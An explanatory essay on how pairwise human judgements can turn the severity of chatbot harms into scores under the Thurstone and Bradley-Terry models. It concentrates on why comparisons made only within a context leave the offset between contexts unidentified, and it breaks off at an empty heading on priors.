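# Comparing the severity of harms across contexts with pairwise human judgements

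## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Pairwise comparison is a way to measure qualities that have no standard unit. People see two items at a time and say which has more of the quality, such as which picture is better, which advertisement is more negative, or which crime is worse. A statistical model then turns the choices into one number per item. The two best-known models are Thurstone's, from 1927, and Bradley and Terry's, from 1952. When the quality is the severity of a harm, whether the numbers can help someone weigh different harms against each other depends on which harms people compared.

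An evaluator might have to decide which of two versions of a chatbot does less damage. Over the same test conversations, version A recommends a dangerous dose of a drug 3 times and leaks somebody's home address 10 times. Version B makes the dosing error 5 times and leaks 4 addresses. B has two more dosing errors and A has six more leaks, so B is worse if one dosing error is more than three times as bad as one leak, and A is worse if it is less than three times as bad. The evaluator therefore needs a judgement about severity as well as the counts. Evaluators already make such judgements. *HALF* (2025), a fairness test for language models, weights its severe, moderate and mild domains 3:2:1 in the total.

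Few people could say confidently whether an overdose is three or thirty times as bad as a leaked address. Asking them which of two harms is worse seems much more promising.

### Six harms in two contexts

One invented example will serve throughout. It has three medical harms and three privacy harms, each the result of a chatbot's answer.

| | Medicine | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest | M1: a healthy person worries needlessly | P1: a stranger learns someone's email address |
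| Middle | M2: a patient delays treatment | P2: a stranger learns someone's home address |
| Worst | M3: a patient takes an overdose | P3: a violent ex-partner learns someone's address |

A large panel of judges compares the medical harms with one another and the privacy harms with one another. In each set, judges pick the worse of two neighbouring harms 75% of the time (M2 over M1, M3 over M2, and likewise for privacy) and the worst over the mildest 90% of the time.

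Six harms make fifteen pairs. The panel has judged the six pairs that fall within medicine or within privacy, but nobody has asked about the nine that compare a medical harm with a privacy harm. Data often have this kind of gap without anyone planning it. People who collect preferences for training language models usually show a judge two answers to the same prompt, and a survey of medical errors will recruit clinicians, who have no special expertise in stalking.

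A study can also compare different kinds of harm directly. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, had 266 Chicago students judge the seriousness of nineteen offences in all 171 possible pairs, including bootlegging with arson and abortion with libel. Of these students, 75.4% thought forgery worse than bootlegging, which gives an idea of what the 75% in the example looks like in practice. The students also placed all four sex offences above every property offence, a result Thurstone could report only because he had paired offences of different kinds.

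### Why comparisons and not ratings

The evaluator could instead ask for a numerical rating on a single severity scale that covers every context. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a study of chatbot safety, uses a seven-point scale on which death and complete financial ruin share the top step, bankruptcy is one step down and job loss is one step below that.

Raters use numerical scales differently. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) point out in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* that even after careful training, the meaning of a score can vary substantially between people, and within one person from day to day. Two raters may agree about the severity of every harm on a list even though one never gives a 7 and the other gives it freely. Asking which of two harms is worse avoids this problem because the answer doesn't depend on how either rater uses the numbers.

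The cleanest test of the two methods used Chinese paintings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts judge the same 150 paintings by pairwise comparison and by rating, so a difference in agreement could not come from different judges or different pictures. Agreement among the experts' rankings, measured from 0 to 1 by Kendall's *W*, was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings. Agreement was higher with comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and aesthetic dimension.

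Pairwise comparisons can also be quicker than ratings. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), an experiment on computer-generated gestures, participants finished a page of comparisons about 6 seconds faster than a page of ratings. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found comparisons faster, and raters agreed with each other more when making them.

This evidence concerns pictures, captions and gestures, so it applies to harms only by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable, since people have no more of a shared numerical scale for harm than for beauty. There is one direct precedent, *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents that act in the physical world. Its severity scores come from two language models and were checked against human comparisons of 30 pairs of hazards. People agreed with the scores in 93.3% of cases. But each pair combined hazards from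 two different severity levels, so the check left out many of the close calls, where agreement would have been harder to get.

The advantage of comparisons over direct scores is also clearer for human judges than for language models. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which human comparisons gave more robust rankings than human ratings. In the paper's own experiments, language models that gave scores directly tended to use the same few numbers, and comparisons did better. But direct scoring matched or beat comparisons when the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it.

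Pairwise comparisons made only within categories don't put the categories on a common scale. The painting experts compared flower-and-bird paintings only with each other, and landscapes only with each other. Zhao and colleagues say the resulting scores have arbitrary units and can't be compared across categories, and they went back to the ratings to get a common scale. Ratings don't automatically provide one either. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk describe LIVE, a well-known set of image-quality scores, whose makers collected ratings in seven sessions with only one type of distortion in each. The sessions produced seven different scales, and the makers had to run eight more experiments, with images from all the sessions, to align them.

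### The terms

A *context* is a set of harms that judges compare with one another under one heading, such as the answers to one prompt or the harms of one domain. The survey's designer decides how to group the harms. P3 could just as well have gone under "physical safety" next to M3, and the survey would then have collected different data on the same six harms. A *within-context pair* is two harms from the same context (M1 and M3), and a *cross-context pair* is two harms from different contexts (M1 and P3).

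A *severity score*, written *u*, is the number that a pairwise model fits to a harm. A *severity weight* is the number by which an evaluator multiplies each occurrence of a harm before summing. Scores can't be used directly as weights because they can be negative. The model uses only the differences between scores, so an overdose could have a score of −2, but using that score as a weight would mean that every overdose improves the chatbot's record.

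"Severity" here means how severe the judges think a harm is. Thurstone defined the seriousness of crimes in the same way, and he granted that his students' judgements might be quite wrong by some objective standard.

Scores from different contexts may not be comparable because they can differ in offset or unit. The *offset* is the constant that an analyst can add to all the scores in one context without changing any prediction about pairs within it. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 2 for three medical harms predict the same choices as scores of 5, 6 and 7. The *unit* is the amount of severity that one point represents in a context. One point may represent more severity in medicine than in privacy.

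Celsius and Fahrenheit differ both in where they put zero (the offset) and in the size of a degree (the unit), so two temperature readings can't be compared without knowing which scale each uses. Suppose one room's thermometer reads 20 and another's reads 60, with neither scale labelled. If both are in Celsius, the second room is far hotter. If the first is in Celsius and the second in Fahrenheit, the first room is warmer, since 20 °C is 68 °F.

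Finally, a quantity is *identified* if, under the model, unlimited data would determine its value. If a shop's customers always buy one loaf and one bottle of milk, and the till records only the total, a week of receipts identifies the combined price, but even ten years of receipts at the same prices wouldn't identify the price of the loaf. That requires a different kind of observation, such as a customer who buys bread alone.

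### What a scale lets anyone say

What an evaluator can do with a set of numbers depends on the kind of scale they form. The standard classification came out of a dispute over whether sensations such as loudness can be measured, which a British scientific committee had debated for seven years without agreeing. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) answered that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers preserve their information. He listed three kinds of scale besides those that only name categories.

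| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | What it adds | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | "M2 is worse than M1" | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | "the gap from M2 to M3 is twice as large as the gap from M1 to M2" | Celsius, Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | multiplying by a positive number | "M3 is twice as bad as M2" | Kelvin, length, duration |

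Temperature shows why the last two differ. Readings of 10, 20 and 40 °C are 50, 68 and 104 °F. The second gap is twice the first on both scales (20 against 10 degrees, 36 against 18), so that comparison doesn't depend on which scale is used. Whether 20 °C is "twice as hot" as 10 °C does depend on the scale, because 20 is twice 10 but 68 is much less than twice 50. *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the Celsius zero is arbitrary and does not mark an absence of temperature. The Kelvin zero does, and on that scale 20 °C is about 3.5% hotter than 10 °C.

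Ordinal scales of harm are common. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians sort bad medical advice into the World Health Organization's five classes: none, mild, moderate, severe, and death. The classes are ordered, but that doesn't imply that the step from mild to moderate equals the step from severe to death. Stevens warned that averages of ordinal numbers are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, though he thought it pointless to outlaw them because they often lead to fruitful results. His warning applies to *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark that averages severity ratings from 0 to 10. On its scale, harms become irreversible at 4 and lethal or catastrophic at 7, but averaging gives the step from 3 to 4 the same weight as the step from 6 to 7.

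Pairwise models are meant to produce a stronger kind of scale, an interval scale. Thurstone reasoned that if 90% of judges think crime A worse than B, and only 55% think B worse than C, then A and B lie further apart than B and C. His scale had no natural zero, so he put zero at vagrancy, which his students judged the least serious crime. Ratios between values on the scale depend on that choice. Seduction has the value 2.273 and forgery 1.562, a ratio of 1.46, but if Thurstone had put vagrancy at 1, the ratio would have been 1.28. The scale therefore doesn't show that the students thought seduction one and a half times as serious as forgery.

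The evaluator needs more than an interval scale to add up harms. If a dosing error has weight 4 and a leaked home address has weight 1, version A totals 22 and version B totals 24, so B is worse. An interval scale allows adding 1 to both weights, but then A totals 35 and B totals 33, so A is worse. The ranking changes because A has 13 incidents and B has only 9. The evaluator therefore needs weights whose zero means "no harm", on a single scale that covers both contexts.

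Not everyone accepts Stevens's scheme. Some physicists held that merely putting things in order isn't measurement at all. In 1993 the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected to using his types to guide the design of statistical software. They argued that this left the classical criticisms unanswered and ignored several decades of developments in data analysis. The dispute is mostly about whether a scale's type should dictate which statistics an analyst may compute. The evaluator needs only the narrower point that a verdict isn't a finding about harm if it changes when someone moves an arbitrary zero.

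### The question

Can we tell from the judges' six percentages whether M1 (needless worry) is worse than P3 (a violent ex-partner getting someone's address)?

In the terms above, the question is whether within-context choices identify the offset between medicine and privacy. The evaluator's sum also depends on whether a point of score represents the same amount of severity in both contexts, and whether a score can be used as a weight at all. The comparison of M1 with P3 comes first because it requires only an order, which is the least that any scale can provide.

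Almost any reader will say that P3 is worse, because they know what violent ex-partners do. The six percentages are the same for medicine as for privacy, and would stay the same if the privacy column held three trivial annoyances that the judges could tell apart equally well.

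## How choice frequencies become severity scores

Thurstone estimated how far apart two crimes were in severity from how unevenly his students split over which was more serious. His model and the Bradley-Terry model both convert a split such as 75 to 25 into a gap between two scores. They use slightly different curves, based on different accounts of how a judge chooses.

### Thurstone's fluctuating impressions

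People sometimes reverse themselves when they compare the same two things twice. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone inferred that a harm such as delayed treatment seems a little more or less severe each time a judge thinks about it. These impressions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Its mean is the harm's score, *u*, and its standard deviation, σ, measures how widely the impressions scatter. To compare two harms, the judge forms one impression of each and picks the harm that seems more severe.

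The judge therefore picks M2 over M1 whenever the impression of M2 minus the impression of M1 is positive. The difference between two normal impressions is also normal. Its average is the gap between the two scores, and its standard deviation depends on both scatters and on *r*, the correlation between the impressions. (The correlation is positive if, for example, a judge in a harsh mood finds both harms worse than usual.) If 75% of votes go to M2, then 75% of this bell curve lies above zero, and a table of the normal distribution shows that its average must be 0.674 standard deviations above zero. With *x* for that number, the general law is

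u₂ − u₁ = x √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

In the study of crimes, seduction scored 2.273 and forgery 1.562, a gap of 0.711. Thurstone estimated their scatters at 0.438 and 0.613. If the judgements of the two crimes are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.438² + 0.613²), or 0.753. The gap is then 0.94 standard deviations, and the formula predicts that 83% of students will call seduction worse. The actual figure was 82%. The predictions for other pairs were off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9. The scores came from the same votes, so this comparison tests whether one scale can summarise the votes, which is a weaker test than predicting new ones.

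The general law has too many unknowns for most surveys. If every pair of harms has its own correlation, each new percentage adds a new unknown. Even with a single correlation for all pairs, Thurstone counted 2*n* − 1 unknowns for *n* items and concluded that a study needs at least five items. The three medical harms supply only three percentages for five unknowns.

He therefore listed five cases, with stronger assumptions as the arithmetic gets easier. Case V, the simplest and the one most people now mean by "Thurstone's model", assumes that the impressions are uncorrelated and that every harm has the same scatter. If that common scatter is the unit of the scale, the law shrinks to

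u₂ − u₁ = 1.414x

Under Case V, which assumes that impressions of every harm scatter equally, three harms give three percentages but only two unknown gaps, so the third percentage can be used as a check. Thurstone thought Case V good enough for rough measurement but warned against assuming equal scatter without an experimental test. If impressions of one kind of harm scatter more widely than impressions of another, a 75% preference between two harms of the first kind reflects a larger gap in severity than a 75% preference between two of the second.

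He also first assumed a single judge answering the same question many times. If the judges are instead a panel whose members each answer once, we must also assume that impressions follow a bell curve from person to person. He considered that safe as long as the group isn't split by prejudices for or against particular features of the items.

### Bradley and Terry's strengths

The second model is older than its name. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who gave competitors in a tournament "playing strengths". Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. Each harm has a positive strength, *v*, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths:

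P(a over b) = vₐ / (vₐ + v_b)

A harm of strength 3 beats a harm of strength 1 in three votes out of four. The score is the natural logarithm of the strength, *u* = ln *v*, and in terms of scores the same formula reads

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(uₐ − u_b))

This is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% when the scores are equal. Solving it for the gap gives the rule that anyone can apply by hand:

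uₐ − u_b = ln( P / (1 − P) )

The fraction in the brackets is the odds, so the gap is the logarithm of the odds. A strength of 9 against 3 means that the panel votes three to one, but the first harm isn't necessarily three times as bad as the second.

### Scores for the medical harms

Seventy-five percent of the judges picked M2 over M1. The odds are 75 to 25, or 3, so the gap between their scores is ln 3, or 1.10. The gap from M2 to M3 is also 1.10, because the same percentage picked M3 over M2. With M1 set to zero, the scores are 0, 1.10 and 2.20, and the strengths are 1, 3 and 9. The model predicts that 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%, of judges would pick M3 over M1, which matches the panel's vote. The privacy harms had the same votes and get the same scores, but measured from a separate zero at P1.

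In Case V, each 75% vote corresponds to a gap of 0.674 standard deviations of the difference. Two such gaps add up to 1.349, and 91.1% of a bell curve lies above a point that far below its average, so Thurstone's model predicts 91% where Bradley and Terry's predicts 90%. The survey would need about 2,700 votes on M3 against M1 to tell these predictions apart, even if the two 75% figures were exact. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk call the differences between the models minor and the choice between them a matter of preference. Their software uses Thurstone's model and sets one unit equal to the gap that produces a 75% vote, so it would score the medical harms 0, 1 and 2.

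Real votes rarely match any set of scores exactly. Suppose 88% had picked M3 over M1 instead of 90%. No Bradley-Terry scores reproduce 75%, 75% and 88% together, so software finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, these scores are 0, 1.05 and 2.09. They predict 74%, 74% and 89%, each about one percentage point off the observed share.

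The choice of curve matters more when votes are lopsided, as a third model helps to show. Dawkins proposed it in 1969, and *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) compares it with the other two. In Dawkins's model, each option has a threshold, and the level of excitation varies randomly. If the level exceeds only one threshold, the person picks that option. If it exceeds both, they pick at random, and if it exceeds neither, they try again.

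| Model | Prediction for M3 over M1 | Gap behind a 99% vote, as a multiple of the gap behind a 75% vote |
|---|---|---|
| Thurstone, Case V | 91.1% | 3.4 |
| Bradley-Terry | 90.0% | 4.2 |
| Dawkins | 87.5% | 5.6 |

Yellott reports that all three models fitted Dawkins's many pairwise choices very well, so the data would give an evaluator little reason to prefer one. But the models give different ratios between the severity gap when 99% of judges agree on which harm is worse and the gap when 75% do. The largest ratio is more than 50% greater than the smallest.

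Unanimous votes are worse, because they make the odds infinite, and so the estimated gap in severity is infinite too. *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) describes someone who always takes six cents over five and always takes $5,000 over nothing. Both percentages are 100, so a model that equates equal percentages with equal gaps would value the extra cent as highly as the $5,000. A survey that uses these models should therefore compare harms close enough in severity that judges disagree about which is worse.

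### Two routes to the Bradley-Terry formula

The formula follows from either of two quite different assumptions. One is the choice axiom, which the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. It states that when people choose from a longer list, the odds of picking one item over another stay the same whatever else is on the list.

Suppose a survey asks which of the three medical harms is the worst, and out of every 13 judges, 9 choose M3, 3 choose M2 and 1 chooses M1. If M1 is removed from the list, the axiom implies that the odds of M3 over M2 are still 9 to 3, so M3 gets 9 / (9 + 3) of the votes, or 75%. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each harm's share of the three-way vote as its strength. Multiplying all three shares by the same number doesn't change these percentages, so the strengths can be 1, 3 and 9 as well as 1/13, 3/13 and 9/13.

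The other approach keeps Thurstone's assumption that impressions fluctuate, but the noise follows a Gumbel distribution instead of a bell curve. The Gumbel distribution has a longer tail on the high side, and the chance that the noise is below *x* is exp(−e^−x). Yellott credits the result to Holman and Marley and proves it with a substitution.

The noise can be written as −ln *Y*, where *Y* is the waiting time, in hours, for a bell that rings at random, once an hour on average. A harm's impression is then *u* − ln *Y*, which equals ln(*v*/*Y*) because *u* = ln *v*. The harm with the largest impression is the one with the smallest *Y*/*v*, which is the waiting time for a bell that rings *v* times an hour on average. The harm picked is therefore the one whose bell rings first. M3's bell rings nine times an hour on average and M2's three times, so on average nine of every twelve rings are M3's.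 Earlier rings don't affect later ones, so the first ring, like any other, is M3's with probability 9/12.

With Gumbel noise, Luce's model and Thurstone's agree for lists of any length. Adams and Messick proved in 1957 that the two models agree on pairs exactly when the difference between two impressions follows a logistic curve. Yellott shows that this doesn't require Gumbel noise, because some unusual kinds of noise also produce logistic differences. Votes on lists of three rule those other kinds out. (Yellott had also conjectured that lists of three would distinguish any two kinds of noise, but later published a counterexample.) Bell-curve noise never reproduces the Bradley-Terry percentages exactly, but it comes so close that pairwise votes reveal little about a judge's mental process.

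Yellott also found an assumption weaker than Luce's that singles out Gumbel noise. If someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk is instead offered *k* identical cups of each, their chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among Thurstone-type models with independent noise, only the Gumbel model guarantees this. Each cup is a separate draw in the model, and the highest of *k* Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted up by ln *k*. All three drinks shift by the same amount, so the chances don't change.

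### What the votes must look like

Software will produce scores from almost any set of votes, even when no scale fits them. A scale for the six harms has only five gaps to adjust, so it usually cannot match an arbitrary set of percentages for all fifteen pairs.

Davidson and Marschak derived conditions that the votes must meet for a scale to exist. They required only that larger percentages go with larger gaps on the scale, and did not specify the curve relating the two. One necessary condition is *weak stochastic transitivity*, which means that if a majority picks M3 over M2 and a majority picks M2 over M1, at least half must pick M3 over M1. Under *strong stochastic transitivity*, the percentage picking M3 over M1 must be at least as large as the larger of the other two percentages. For exactly three harms, the strong condition is also sufficient. The medical votes of 75%, 75% and 90% meet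 it.

With more harms, the choice frequencies must also satisfy the *quadruple condition*. If at least as many judges pick *a* over *b* as pick *c* over *d*, then at least as many must pick *a* over *c* as pick *b* over *d*. This is because if uₐ − u_b is at least as large as u_c − u_d, adding u_b − u_c to both sides shows that uₐ − u_c is at least as large as u_b − u_d.

The panel voted 75% for M3 over M2 and 75% for P3 over P2. If a single scale with a single curve covers all six harms, the condition requires the percentage who would pick M3 over P3 to equal the percentage who would pick M2 over P2. The panel compared neither pair, so its answers can't show whether the two percentages are equal.

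For short lists, the quadruple condition is necessary but not sufficient. Davidson and Marschak prove that it becomes sufficient when the set of options includes one at every intermediate level, and they report a similar theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu. With such a set, the votes also determine the scale except for the choice of zero and unit.

The Bradley-Terry model is stricter than any of these conditions because it requires the odds to multiply. Suppose 75% of votes rate harm A as worse than B, and 75% rate B as worse than C. The odds are 3 to 1 for each pair, so the model predicts odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, for A over C. If the actual figure is 80%, the votes satisfy strong transitivity and some scale exists for them, but the odds are only 4 to 1 and the model fits badly. Case V also fits badly, since it predicts 91%.

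One pair of offences in Thurstone's data doesn't match the scale. When students compared the two directly, 56% called homicide worse than rape, but rape got the higher score because of how students judged each against the other seventeen offences. Thurstone thought the sample might explain the mismatch. With 266 students, 56% is about two standard errors from an even split, so chance is a possible but weak explanation.

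### Duplicates and near-duplicates

Luce's axiom also applies to choices among more than two options, and Debreu criticised it for those cases in a 1960 review of Luce's book. He imagined a listener choosing among a recording of Debussy's quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. The listener chooses the Debussy over either Beethoven with probability 3/5 and has no preference between the Beethovens. These choices fit strengths of 3 for the Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven, so when all three recordings are available, the axiom gives the Debussy a probability of only 3/7. The axiom therefore implies that adding a second Beethoven recording would make a listener who usually chose Debussy over Beethoven choose Beethoven more often.

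The same thing can happen in a survey of harms. Suppose 60% of judges think a delayed treatment (M2) is worse than a leaked home address (P2), and the survey lists the leak twice in slightly different words. If judges must pick the worst of the three, most of the 60% will still pick the delay, and the remaining judges will split between the two versions of the leak. The model predicts that only 43% will pick the delay, because it treats the two versions as independent draws, as if each gave the judge a separate chance to be shocked by the leak. The extra draws cancelled out in the drinks example because every option had the same number of copies, but here only the leak is duplicated.

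Debreu's example is not a problem for surveys that use only pairwise comparisons, because its votes of 60%, 60% and 50% fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Problems can arise when a survey asks judges to pick the worst of three or more items, or to rank them all, and researchers analyse the answers with the Plackett-Luce model. Fang and colleagues explain that this model extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists and that Luce's axiom is its defining property.

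Near-duplicates can also make pairwise votes violate strong transitivity. Take P2 and a slightly worse version of it, in which the stranger learns the person's home address and phone number. Almost everyone will call the second version worse, say 95%. Suppose judges split evenly between P2 and M2. Strong transitivity then requires at least 95% to call the version with the phone number worse than M2. The real figure is probably much lower, perhaps 55%, because a judge who thinks a delayed treatment is worse than a leaked address won't usually change their mind over a phone number.

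Thurstone's general law can account for this. Impressions of the two leaks rise and fall together, since a judge who finds one alarming finds the other alarming too. Their correlation is close to 1, so the difference between them hardly fluctuates, and a tiny gap in severity is enough for a 95% vote. Case V can't represent some pairs being more correlated than others. A correlation that is the same for every pair is harmless, because, as Yellott shows, it cancels out of all predictions. Fitting either Case V or Bradley-Terry would produce a large gap between the two leaks, when the judges only found them easy to compare. Severity surveys seem especially prone to this error, because grouping harms by type puts variants of the same harm next to each other.

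### Harms that are worse in different ways

A cycle is a more obvious failure, and it can arise with just three medical harms. A is agonising, lasts an hour and affects ten people. B is moderately painful, lasts for years and affects one person. C is mildly painful, lasts for weeks and affects a hundred people. One third of the judges care most about pain and rank the harms A, B, C from most to least severe. Another third care most about duration and rank them B, C, A. The last third care most about the number of people affected and rank them C, A, B.

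Two thirds of this panel think A is worse than B, two thirds think B is worse than C, and two thirds think C is worse than A. This violates even weak transitivity, although every judge is consistent. The Bradley-Terry model gives the three harms equal scores and predicts an even split on every pair. A reader who saw only the scores would conclude that the panel finds the three harms equally bad, which none of the judges believes. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk likewise attribute natural cycles to items with several aspects, where different aspects matter most in different comparisons.

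An analyst can catch this before trusting the scores by comparing the predicted and observed percentages for each pair. The check only works on pairs that judges have compared, and a context with three harms gives at most three percentages, only one more than the minimum needed to calculate the scores.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Some extensions keep a numerical model but no longer give each harm a single severity. Fang and colleagues describe mixture models, in which the judges belong to several hidden groups and each group has its own Bradley-Terry scores. A mixture with three groups would describe the panel above well, but the evaluator would have three severities for each harm and still have to decide how much weight to give each group. Fang and colleagues also call these mixtures notoriously difficult to analyse. Other methods place items in a space with several dimensions, which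 Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk think makes the final result harder to interpret.

Another approach keeps one score per harm but learns the curve from the votes (Yamasaki, 2026, *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*). It starts with the logistic curve and fits the scores. It then holds the scores fixed and finds the curve that best matches the votes, requiring only that the curve never fall as the gap between scores grows and that swapping the two items turn *P* into 1 − *P*. It keeps alternating between fitting the scores and fitting the curve. This method could fit votes of 75%, 75% and 80%. In simulations and on football, baseball and tennis results, Yamasaki found that it could improve both predictions and rankings.

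The learned curve has two drawbacks. Fitting the scores no longer has a single optimum, so the procedure can stop at scores that aren't the best available. The curve can also have flat stretches, which may make two harms with different scores come out as an exact tie. Yamasaki regards such ties as an advantage when there are too few votes to separate two items.

For severity, the greater loss is in the spacing between harms. Suppose 80% of judges pick M2 over M1, 70% pick M3 over M2 and 90% pick M3 over M1. The Bradley-Terry gaps are 1.39 and 0.85, which puts M2 62% of the way from M1 to M3. With a free curve, the votes establish only that the gap between M1 and M2 is larger than the gap between M2 and M3, so M2 can be anywhere from just above halfway to just below M3. The 62% figure comes from the logistic curve, and the three percentages can't confirm it. In the original example, by contrast,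 both gaps come from 75% votes, so M2 is exactly halfway for any curve that rises steadily.

An older "nonparametric" version of the model also produces no scores. It assumes that the order of the items is known and finds the table of percentages that best fits the votes, with the percentages required to rise along that order. Yamasaki notes that it fits the votes it learned from at least as well as the isotonic model does, but it gives the evaluator only a ranking and a table, without scores whose gaps can be compared.

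Because of the possible ties, Yamasaki ranks items by their Borda count, which adds up an item's predicted share of the vote against every other item. This is a sensible way to order harms that judges have compared with one another, but the count depends on which harms are in the set. M2 gets 75% of the vote against M1 and 25% against M3, an average of 50%, and P2 has the same average among the privacy harms. Adding three trivial medical harms that M2 beats 95% of the time raises its average to 77% while P2 stays at 50%, even though nobody has changed their mind about either harm.

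## Why comparisons within a context leave its offset free

The panel's six percentages can't settle whether needless worry (M1) is worse than a violent ex-partner learning someone's address (P3). The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both predict votes from differences between scores. If an analyst adds the same number *b* to the scores of two harms *i* and *j*, the difference stays the same:

(uᵢ + b) − (uⱼ + b) = uᵢ − uⱼ

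The likelihood (the probability of the observed votes, given a set of scores) depends only on these differences. So if every vote compares two harms from the same context, adding *b* to every score in that context doesn't change the likelihood.

The proof doesn't use the shape of the curve, so it holds for Thurstone's bell curve, for the logistic curve and for a curve learned from the votes. Asking judges to rank all three medical harms at once also leaves the offset free. Adding *b* to the scores multiplies every strength by e^b, and the Plackett-Luce model's predictions depend only on the ratios between strengths.

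In the example, adding 2.2 to the medical scores changes them from 0, 1.1 and 2.2 to 2.2, 3.3 and 4.4, and changes their strengths from 1, 3 and 9 to 9, 27 and 81. The privacy scores stay at 0, 1.1 and 2.2.

| Predicted vote | Medicine at 0, 1.1, 2.2 | Medicine at 2.2, 3.3, 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| M2 over M1 | 75% | 75% |
| M3 over M2 | 75% | 75% |
| M3 over M1 | 90% | 90% |
| M1 over P3 | 10% | 50% |
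| M2 over P2 | 50% | 90% |
| M3 over P3 | 50% | 90% |

The panel voted only on the pairs in the top three rows (and on the privacy pairs, where nothing changes). Both sets of scores fit those votes perfectly, but they give different predictions for every pair the panel didn't see. Adding another 2.2 to the medical scores would keep the fit perfect while predicting that 90% of judges think needless worry is worse than the ex-partner.

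Collecting more votes would measure the gaps within each context more precisely, but it would give no information about the offset. With 100 votes on each of the six pairs, the log-likelihood is −289.95 for both columns of the table. With a million votes on each pair, it is about −2.9 million for both.

### Counting the free constants

In a larger survey, the comparison graph shows how many offsets are left free. It has a point for each harm and a line between any two harms that judges have compared. The six harms form two triangles with no line between them.

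Within a triangle, choosing a score for M1 fixes the other two scores, because M2 must be 1.1 higher than M1 and M3 must be 1.1 higher than M2. The same is true along any unbroken path of lines, so a context doesn't need a line for every pair. In medicine, the lines M1–M2 and M2–M3 would be enough.

Fang and colleagues state that one constraint, such as making all the scores sum to zero, identifies every score as long as the graph is connected. If the graph falls into *K* unconnected groups, the path argument applies to each group separately, so each group has its own free constant. With *n* harms, the votes then identify *n* − *K* independent gaps (four in the example).

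One of the *K* constants can be set arbitrarily, because adding the same amount to every score changes no comparison. The other *K* − 1 determine where the groups sit relative to one another. For medicine and privacy, that is one number. For a dataset of 1,000 prompts in which judges compare only answers to the same prompt, it is 999. Only comparisons between groups can reduce this number. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) analyses comparisons between answers to different prompts.

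A connected graph identifies the scores, but a finite sample of votes may still have no finite best estimate. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, use a stricter condition that Ford published in 1957. For every split of the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item from the other group at least once. Suppose M3 and P1 are the only medical and privacy harms that judges compare with each other, and every judge calls M3 worse. The graph is now connected, but the likelihood keeps rising as the medical scores move up relative to the privacy scores, so no finite offset fits best.

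When Ford's condition fails, Wu and colleagues think it more reasonable to analyse the groups separately. This is sensible advice for someone who wants separate rankings of medical and privacy harms, but the evaluator with two chatbots needs to add the severity of dosing errors and leaked addresses into one total.

### What the usual constraints assume

Software has to report a number for each harm, so it adds a constraint. A *reference constraint* sets one item's score to zero, and a *sum constraint* makes all the scores sum to zero. If the graph is connected, both give the same gaps between harms, and the choice affects only the reported uncertainty. Wu and colleagues prove that the sum constraint gives the smallest total variance and show that a badly chosen reference item can add its own uncertainty to every other score.

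If the graph isn't connected, a single constraint on the sum of the scores leaves the offset between contexts free. For example, medicine and privacy could both have scores of −1.1, 0 and 1.1, or medicine could have 0, 1.1 and 2.2 while privacy has −2.2, −1.1 and 0. All six scores sum to zero either way, but the predicted vote for M1 over P3 is 10% in the first case and 50% in the second.

An analyst can get a unique answer by making the scores sum to zero within each context. This assumes that the average medical harm on the list is as severe as the average privacy harm, which the judges were not asked to assess. It also makes comparisons across contexts depend on which other harms are listed. Suppose the designer adds a fourth privacy harm, P0, in which a stranger learns someone's first name, and it scores 1.1 below P1. The centred privacy scores are now −1.65, −0.55, 0.55 and 1.65, while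 the medical scores are still −1.1, 0 and 1.1. P3 (the ex-partner) used to tie with M3 (the overdose), but the model now predicts that 63% of judges would call P3 worse.

Some software makes the strengths sum to one instead, and Wu and colleagues point out that this isn't equivalent to making the scores sum to zero. If an analyst makes the strengths sum to one within each context, with P0 on the list, M3 has a strength of 0.692 and P3 has 0.675, so the overdose now ranks as narrowly worse than the ex-partner. The votes are the same in both analyses, so the reversal comes entirely from the choice of constraint.

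Setting one reference item to zero in each context makes an equally strong assumption. Setting M1 and P1 to zero assumes that needless worry is exactly as bad as a leaked email address, and setting M3 and P3 to zero assumes that an overdose is exactly as bad as a violent ex-partner learning someone's address. In the original example, with three harms on each list, all these conventions give the same offset only because the percentages are identical in the two contexts, so their agreement isn't evidence that the offset is right.

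### What priors and regularisation assume

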